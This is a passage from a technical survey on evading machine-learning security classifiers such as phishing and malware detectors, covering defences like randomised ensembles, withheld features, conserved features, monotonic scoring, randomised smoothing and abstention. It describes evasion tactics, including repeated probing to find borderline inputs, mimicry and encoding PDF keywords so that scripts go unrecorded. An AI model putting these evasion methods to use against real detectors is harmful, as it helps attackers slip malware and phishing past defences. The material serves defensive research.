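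Sethi and colleagues tested another form of randomness, in which the ensemble's vote sets the probability of acceptance. If 80% of its members vote "legitimate", the classifier accepts the input 80% of the time. An attacker who trusted every answer succeeded 22.9% less often on average. But one who submitted each probe five times, and kept only those accepted every time, came within 5.1% of the success rate against a similar ensemble without randomness.

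Repetition works because it separates strong inputs from borderline ones. An input with a 95% chance of acceptance passes five times in a row 77% of the time, and one with a 60% chance does so only 8% of the time. A classifier with a fixed threshold of 50% would accept both, so the attacker could not tell them apart. The randomness therefore lets the attacker estimate how far each input is from the threshold, which accept-or-reject answers normally hide. This takes five times as many queries.

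A defender could give identical inputs the same random answer every time, but the attacker could then change an irrelevant detail before each submission to get a new one. Randomness also harms legitimate users, since a genuine message with 90% of the votes would be lost one time in ten.

### Withheld features

The attacker can't use the classifier's verdicts to learn about features that don't affect those verdicts. Sethi and colleagues therefore propose leaving some informative features out of the deployed classifier and using them to monitor the inputs it accepts. In their test, they left out a random half of these features. The attacker again used his own ensemble to discard borderline probes.

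| Dataset | Borderline share, all features in use | Borderline share, half withheld | Attacks that a model trained on the withheld features flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 10 features | 1% | 17% | 33% |
| Mouse movements | 0.2% | 7.5% | 35% |
| Phishing websites | 19% | 56% | 53% |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 22% | 65% | 68% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 16% | 52% | 68% |

Withholding features from the attacker did not prevent evasion, and about 99% of the attacks still succeeded. But it raised the share of borderline cases by 28 percentage points on average, so the defender would have a better chance of noticing an attack. It also reduced accuracy on unmodified data by up to 4.6 percentage points.

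Withholding features helped least on mouse movements, where fewer than one attack in twelve was borderline even with half the features withheld. On the artificial and mouse data, a model trained on the withheld features also missed about two-thirds of the attacks. Such a model can replace the original after an attack, but the attacker can start probing it too once its verdicts are visible, so the defender can use the withheld features only once.

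Sethi and colleagues say that their proposal does not directly violate Kerckhoffs's principle, because the attacker knows that all the features exist and is merely wrong about which ones matter. That argument is weak because an attacker who knows about the method will distrust any plausible feature that seems to have no effect, and will imitate that feature of legitimate inputs too. A mimicry attack like Šrndić and Laskov's would reproduce many withheld features even if the attacker didn't know that they mattered. Sethi and colleagues also assume that the attacker lacks the defender's training data, but a phisher can easily save a copy of a bank's real login page.

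### What attackers do in practice

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that this is why security practitioners have not prioritised defences against adversarial inputs. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning detector was being used to detect phishing websites.

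In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 samples, which lay close to its threshold and needed an expert's judgement. When Apruzzese and colleagues examined them, the vast majority turned out to be unlike anything in the training data. They looked more closely at a small subset of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades but still worked. In a later talk, two of the team counted 11 evasion tactics in current use, according to Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?*

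Phishers were therefore reaching borderline regions without using the search methods that researchers study. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to natural changes that its developers could not have predicted. They found no sign that anyone had calculated a gradient, but acknowledge they can't prove that nobody does.

The choice of sample makes that proof even harder. A careful attacker pushes the score well past the threshold, as Biggio and colleagues advised, or discards borderline probes, like the attacker in Sethi and colleagues' simulation. The detector would have accepted such an attacker's pages with confidence, so they would not be among the 9,000 uncertain ones. The study therefore gives good evidence about ordinary phishers but little about the most skilful ones.

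An evasion contest in 2021 gives some idea of how skilled people attack a classifier they cannot inspect. Contestants had to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners' attack was more efficient in queries, but a criminal may care more about working hours. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences and found that none counted human effort as part of what an attack requires.

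A phisher also has to fool people after he has fooled the classifier. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* that many phishing detectors check whether a page visually resembles a well-known brand's site. Victims rely on the same resemblance, so changes that hide it from the detector may also make the page less convincing. In the user studies in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), participants recognised 51% of ordinary phishing pages and 62% of adversarial ones. They recognised 85% of the adversarial pages altered with typing errors. The attacker still gains if the detector would have blocked the ordinary page, but he loses some victims.

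### The dispute over secrecy

Defenders of secrecy point out that real attackers lack most of what researchers give attackers in experiments. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient-based attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors, because outsiders cannot access the gradients and the detectors are not designed to answer their queries. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that such attacks are especially impractical against detectors that keep changing.

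Some systems don't give the attacker a usable verdict. Facebook's spam detector combines the results of several layers and doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may be unable to tell which action caused the response. Apruzzese and colleagues call such systems invisible. They see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are the most common.

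Secrecy does least to stop simple attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* reports the view that the most practical attacks on intrusion detectors are blind changes, which require no queries and no knowledge of the model. *Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors* (2022) says that real attackers have partial knowledge, and that very simple changes often let their pages evade existing detectors relatively easily.

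An attacker can also search systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, much as Xu and colleagues did with PDF files. Attackers have not been seen using gradients, but that may only be because easier methods are enough.

A classifier is also hard to keep secret once it runs on other people's computers. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* studied the source code of Google Chrome over three years, from version 79 to 108, and reverse-engineered its phishing detection. It found that Google could update the detection model without updating the browser's core. A secret that the defender can replace so easily fits Kerckhoffs's principle better than one that has to last for years.

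Secrecy protects a classifier only to the extent that attackers do worse without the secret information. Šrndić and Laskov's attack on PDFrate worked nearly as well without knowledge of the training data and learning algorithm as with it, so keeping those secret gave little protection. But if an attacker could practise only on PDFrate, almost none of his evasions would have worked against Hidost.

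Secrecy also hurts defenders, because it excludes researchers who might find weaknesses before attackers do. Apruzzese and colleagues report that working systems open to security research are hard to find. They suggest that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws and publish outlines of how their systems fit together.

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Kerckhoffs's principle concerns the best attack available to someone who knows the system, while defenders of secrecy care about how long it takes a typical attacker to find one that works. Sethi and colleagues distinguish the time an attacker needs to evade a classifier, δ_P, from the time the defender needs to notice and fix it, δ_R. If the two sides take turns, and each repair forces the attacker to start again, evasion works for a share

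δ_R / (δ_P + δ_R)

of the time. Suppose secrecy makes the attacker take 20 days instead of one, and the defender needs five days to respond. Evasion then works 20% of the time instead of 83%. If nobody notices the evasion, however, it keeps working, and all that secrecy has gained is a delay of 19 days.

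## Features and classifiers whose security can be checked

A defender who keeps the features secret still has only failed attacks as evidence of security, and that evidence can depend on which software library the tester uses. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, ran 102 attacks on nine image classifiers and scored each attack by how close it came to the best result any attack achieved. On CIFAR-10, the same attack scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. A defender who tested with the second library would have thought the classifiers much more robust than they were.

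Some designs restrict the features, the scoring function or the verdicts so that a definite claim about security follows, or at least becomes easier to test. The restriction reduces accuracy or requires more work, and the claim covers only some of the things attackers do.

### Features the attacker has to keep

A malicious PDF that works through a script needs both the script and the entry that starts it when someone opens the file. Features that record parts an attack needs, like these, are called conserved features. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, looked for them in four PDF detectors. Two were versions of Hidost, the original with 6,087 features and a later one that merges equivalent places in a file and has 961. The other two were copies of PDFrate with 135 features, one using the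 measured values and the other recording only whether each value was zero.

Their program deletes the objects of a malicious file one at a time and opens each resulting file in a sandbox. If the malicious behaviour continues, the attacker can do without that object. If it stops, the program puts an object from a legitimate file in the same place, since the attack may work as long as some object is there. A feature counts as conserved for the file if deleting its object and replacing it each stop the attack.

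Malicious files differ in which features they need, so the program then combines the results across files. It drops a feature, along with any features that depend on it, if at least three times as many files can do without it as need it. This left eight conserved features for the original Hidost, seven for the later version and four for the yes/no version of PDFrate. Tong and colleagues did not define conserved features for measured values.

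Ordinary feature selection misses many of these features because it favours features that differ between malicious and legitimate files. Every working PDF has pages, so the entry for pages barely helps distinguish the two classes, but a malicious file may still need it. Many malicious files lack an author's name, which makes that feature informative, but an attacker can easily add one. When Tong and colleagues used a standard selection method to reduce the original Hidost to eight features, only three of them were conserved. The method had to keep 510 features to include all eight conserved ones.

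A detector that uses only conserved features is hard to evade but not very accurate. At a setting that raised false alarms on 4% of legitimate files, it missed 11% of unmodified malicious ones. Tong and colleagues therefore kept all the features and used the conserved ones to improve adversarial training. This training usually simulates attacks on feature lists, because attacks on real files are slow. But a simulated attacker who can change any feature may "evade" the detector by deleting the script, which would make a real file harmless. In their version, the simulated attacker solves

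minimise g(x) + λ·c(x⁰, x), subject to xᵢ = x⁰ᵢ for every conserved feature i,

where x⁰ is the original malicious feature list, c is the cost of changing it and λ sets how much that cost counts. They add the resulting feature lists to the training data, retrain the detector and repeat.

The table shows the share of 100 malicious files that the detectors still caught after attempts to disguise the files with Xu and colleagues' evolutionary search.

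| Detector | No hardening | Trained on the same search | Trained on simulated attacks | Trained on simulated attacks that keep conserved features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidost, original | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost, later version | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFrate, measured values | 2% | 96% | 100% | – |
| PDFrate, yes/no values | 100% | not needed | 100% | 100% |

Xu and colleagues had evaded the original Hidost with every file. Tong and colleagues found and fixed a fault in the code that computed Hidost's features, which explains the 16%. They were also surprised that PDFrate withstood the search once they had reduced its measurements to yes-or-no values. A likely reason is that inserting 67 pages greatly changes a page count but doesn't change whether the file has pages.

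Training on Xu and colleagues' search looks like the best choice for the original Hidost, and for the later version it came within two percentage points of training with conserved features. But detectors trained on the search often failed against other attacks. Most of them caught nothing when the attack used a neural network to learn which features to add, whereas detectors trained with conserved features caught every file. Training with conserved features reduced accuracy on ordinary files only slightly, mainly at settings that allow very few false alarms.

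A second new attack targeted the conserved features. A PDF's author can write the characters of a keyword as numeric codes, which PDF readers decode but the copies of PDFrate did not. The script was still in the file, but the feature that should have recorded it was 0. A detector that used only conserved features then missed every file. The yes/no version of PDFrate, hardened with conserved features, still caught 98%, presumably because it also used other evidence.

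A complex detector can therefore use conserved features, provided that the feature map reliably registers what the attacker has to keep. The evidence for robustness is empirical and does not amount to a proof, though it covers attacks more varied than those used in training.

### Scores that added content cannot lower

A classifier is monotonic if raising a feature value can never lower its score. Suppose the attacker can only make edits that leave each feature value the same or raise it. Then every permitted edit of a flagged file x gives

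φ(x′) ≥ φ(x), and therefore g(φ(x′)) ≥ g(φ(x)) ≥ t,

so the classifier still flags the file. Side effects don't matter, because they can't lower a feature value either. Against such an attacker, the true security level S is simply the share of unmodified malicious files that the classifier flags. A defender can estimate this from an ordinary test set, without having to imagine the best attack.

The PDF detector that added 2 points for each script and subtracted 0.1 for each page is not monotonic, which is why adding 5,000 blank pages to a malicious file let it evade detection. If the designer removes the page feature, a file with ten scripts scores 20 however many pages it has. But a legitimate 200-page manual with three scripts, which used to score −14, now scores 6, above the threshold of 5. The detector has to ignore signs that a file is harmless, such as a high page count, because an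 attacker could fake them.

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to Windows programs. For each feature, they asked whether an attacker could easily change it, and in which direction. Removing a digital signature is easy, for instance, but getting a trusted company to sign malware is hard. They dropped features that an attacker could easily change both ways, such as the internet addresses a program contacts, and kept eight of 13 categories at least in part. They also used a single feature for library functions loaded when a program starts and those loaded while it is running, because attackers can easily switch between the two.

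Incer and colleagues trained and tested the monotonic classifier on more than a million programs. It detected 62% of malware, with false alarms on 1% of legitimate programs. Its detection rate was about 13% lower than that of an ordinary classifier with unrestricted features, a drop they call the "cost of security".

Microsoft explains that an attacker would have to remove malicious features to evade a monotonic model. This is harder than adding harmless ones but not always impossible. Only about a quarter of the files that Xu and colleagues' search found to evade Hidost used additions alone. The monotonic model's guarantee doesn't cover attacks that include deletions, although the additions in them would no longer help.

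The same principle works for detectors that watch a program as it runs. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, new lines in the log of a program's activity can raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious but never lower it, so the detector can stop the program as soon as that probability crosses the threshold.

### Monotonic features as well as monotonic scores

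Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove that any detector that withstands a given set of edits can be rewritten as a monotonic classifier on suitably transformed features. In the extreme case, the only feature is the detector's own verdict, 1 for malicious and 0 for legitimate. If no permitted edit can turn a 1 into a 0, edits can never lower that feature. The loss of accuracy therefore comes from the available features, not from monotonicity itself, but the theorem does not show how to find better ones.

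Gimenez and colleagues compared EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, with 40 features they chose because attackers can't easily lower them. They ran eight attacks on 200 malicious Windows programs, with a limit of one minute per attack. In the table, AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random malicious program a higher score than a random legitimate one.

| Detector | AUC, 40 features | Withstood attack, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | Withstood attack, EMBER |
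|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |

On EMBER, the monotonic trees were no harder to evade than ordinary ones. Some EMBER features are proportions, such as each byte's share of the program's readable text. Adding text lowers the share of any byte that is less frequent in the new text than in the old, so these features can go down as well as up, and a monotonic score then gives no guarantee against evasion.

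The several thousand EMBER features raised the random forest's AUC by only 1.6 points, while the share of programs that withstood attack fell from 98.5% to 81%. Here a small set of well-chosen features was much harder to evade than a large one. Of the detectors in the table, only the monotonic trees with 40 features have a guarantee, so the random forest's 98.5% might well fall if the attacks ran for longer than a minute.

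Gimenez and colleagues also tried to learn monotonic features from examples of attacks. For example, if malware authors replace calls to the Windows function CreateFile with calls to the equivalent CreateFileEx, both counts change, but their sum stays the same. Their program, ERDALT, learns weighted sums of features, chosen so that none of the attacks in its training examples can lower the sums, and feeds them to a monotonic neural network. Since the sums are linear, a series of these attacks can't lower them either.

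With EMBER features, ERDALT had an AUC of 93.0% and withstood attack for 96% of programs, compared with 91.6% and 82% for an ordinary neural network. ERDALT would be provably robust if its examples included every possible edit. In practice they include only some, so its robustness is again measured rather than proven.

### Rich features under a monotonic score

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, show how to combine much more complex features with a guarantee. Their detector, MalSets, judges Android apps from lists of text strings, such as the permissions an app requests and the functions it calls. A language-processing model turns each string s into a list of numbers, and a small neural network converts that list into 200 signals h₁(s), …, h₂₀₀(s). For each signal, MalSets keeps only the largest value that occurs anywhere in the app:

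score = b + the sum over signals j of wⱼ · max over strings s of hⱼ(s), with every wⱼ ≥ 0.

Adding a string can't lower a maximum, and no weight is negative, so the score can't fall. The functions hⱼ can be as complicated as the designer likes, because the guarantee depends only on the last two steps.

Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets on 224,965 apps from Google Play, using the first year for training. Their attacks transplanted up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps into each malicious one. The table compares ordinary detectors with monotonic versions. The strongest attack, which had full access to the detector, never succeeded against the monotonic versions.

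| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotonic | Attack success, ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 30.5% | 23.6% | 100% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 100% |
| Neural network | 37.5% | 13.1% | 100% |
| MalSets design | 48.1% | 38.4% | 96.5% |

The scores are low partly because the test period runs up to three years past the first training data, and apps change. Monotonicity still lowers MalSets' F1 score by a fifth, but the score remains slightly higher than the ordinary neural network's.

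Richer features reduce the accuracy a classifier loses by being monotonic. If a legitimate app contains every feature of a malicious one, a monotonic classifier must score the legitimate app at least as high, so it can't flag the malware without a false alarm. Herzog and colleagues found that this applied to 32% of malware with a fixed list of 10,000 features, 14% with 100,000, and 3% when the detector used every string. Extra features usually give an attacker more ways to lower the score by adding content, but added content can't lower a monotonic score, so the extra features can only help the defender tell the classes apart.

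The guarantee assumes that the edited app still yields every string the original did. Herzog and colleagues exclude attacks that remove or disguise strings, though they acknowledge that such attacks are feasible. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who hides a function's name, as the numeric codes hid keywords in PDF files, or one who poisons the training data.

### A guaranteed distance

Other guarantees allow edits in any direction but limit their size. Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each and gives the verdict that most copies receive. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in every measurement. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common verdict and p_B the probability of the next most common. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that no change shorter than

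R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the smoothed verdict. Length here means straight-line distance. Φ⁻¹, which has nothing to do with the feature map φ, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

With two classes, a flat boundary between them is the worst case for the defender. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the malicious side of a flat boundary, the original lies 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from it, and "malicious" keeps its majority until a change covers that distance. If the boundary has any other shape but the same share of copies falls on the malicious side, the change needed to overturn the majority is at least as large.

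The proof uses only the votes, so the underlying classifier can have any number of features and interactions. This avoids the enormous number of cases that exact verification of a neural network may have to check. The method takes extra computing time, and it reduces accuracy because the classifier has to label noisy inputs. The probabilities are also estimates. If the classifier gives all 1,000 noisy copies the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.5 and two classes, this gives a radius of about 1.23.

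A distance of 0.64, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, changes each value by about 3/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is less than half the common limit of 8/255.

For malware, the same distance may not cover a change to even one feature. Switching a yes/no feature from 0 to 1 moves the input a distance of 1, which is more than 0.64. One of the edit sequences that evaded Hidost changed 23 features, a distance of √23 ≈ 4.8. To cover it with the same votes, σ would have to be about 3.7, and noise that strong would obscure the difference between having a feature and lacking it.

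Versions of smoothing for malware measure distance in edits to the file's bytes instead. Herzog and colleagues note that their guarantees still cover only edits of limited size. Gimenez and colleagues consider such limits unrealistic, because an attacker can edit the file freely as long as the malware still works. They add that smoothing significantly lowered accuracy in earlier work on Windows malware.

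The designer can choose a distance measure that better fits the attacker's edits. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) defines a distance on the tree of objects in a PDF and trains classifiers with verified guarantees against edits within a set limit, for example inserting pages from legitimate documents. The distance limit has to stay small to keep false alarms low.

These guarantees are local, so each covers only the inputs near one given input. They also show only that the verdict is stable, not that it is correct. The malicious PDF with 5,000 blank pages scored −480, so a smoothed version of that detector could certify it as harmless with a large radius. Monotonicity is a global property, which holds for every possible input. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) applies formal verification to global properties.

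### Declining to decide

A classifier can also label an input "uncertain" when it can't classify it reliably. In *When a Tree Falls*, Smutz and Stavrou (2016) added this third output to their own detector, PDFrate. Its trees are trained on different samples of the features and training files. If nearly all the trees agree, PDFrate outputs their verdict. Otherwise, it outputs "uncertain".

The classifier could withhold a verdict whenever between 25% and 75% of its trees vote "malicious". Šrndić and Laskov's attacks lowered their files' median score, the share of trees voting "malicious", to between 28% and 42%, depending on what the attacker knew. Under this rule, at least half of those files would not have passed as benign.

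Smutz and Stavrou tested the method on more than 100,000 PDFs, many of them from a real network. The trees largely agreed on the vast majority of ordinary files, so the detector set aside only a small portion. It labelled most evasion attempts "uncertain", including nine kinds of mimicry from two earlier studies. In a test on more than 100,000 Android apps, it gave most malware of a new kind the same label.

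Smutz and Stavrou found that training each member of the ensemble on a random subset of the features mattered most. An attacker who imitates only some features of legitimate files then splits the vote. Complex features help here because, with only a few features, the members would resemble one another and tend to be fooled together.

An analyst or a slower tool, such as a sandbox, then has to decide the uncertain cases. If a company receives 10,000 attachments a day and the detector leaves 1% of them undecided, an analyst who needs five minutes for each has more than eight hours of work. The company must also choose between delivering these files immediately, which lets any malicious ones through, and holding them until they are checked, which delays legitimate ones. An attacker could also fill the review queue with harmless but unusual files.

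Abstaining when an ensemble's members disagree also gives no guarantee, because an attacker can aim for inputs on which they agree. Sethi and colleagues' simulated attacker did this by discarding every probe on which the members of its own ensemble disagreed.

As of 2026, research on malware often treats abstention as part of a cycle in which analysts label the least certain cases and the detector learns from them. In Herzog and colleagues' experiments, analysts label the 400 least certain apps each month, about 8.5% of an average month's apps. The table shows how often the attack with full access succeeded under three conditions.

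| Detector | Analysts never see the attacked apps | Attacker stops once the detector accepts the app | Attacker continues until the app also avoids review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random forest | 100% | 79.6% | 72.7% |
| MalSets design, not monotonic | 96.5% | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| MalSets | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Review greatly helped the non-monotonic MalSets design, even when the attacker tried to avoid review, but it did not help the weighted sum. Which of the two MalSets designs is better depends on how much malware attackers disguise. With no attacks, the non-monotonic version had the higher F1 score, 48.1% against 38.4%. When attackers modified every malicious app and tried to avoid review, the non-monotonic version's score fell to 30.3%, while the monotonic version's stayed at 38.4%.

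These results probably overstate how well review works. The simulated analysts take their labels from the dataset, so a well-disguised app never fools them, whereas a real analyst would have to recognise the app as malicious.
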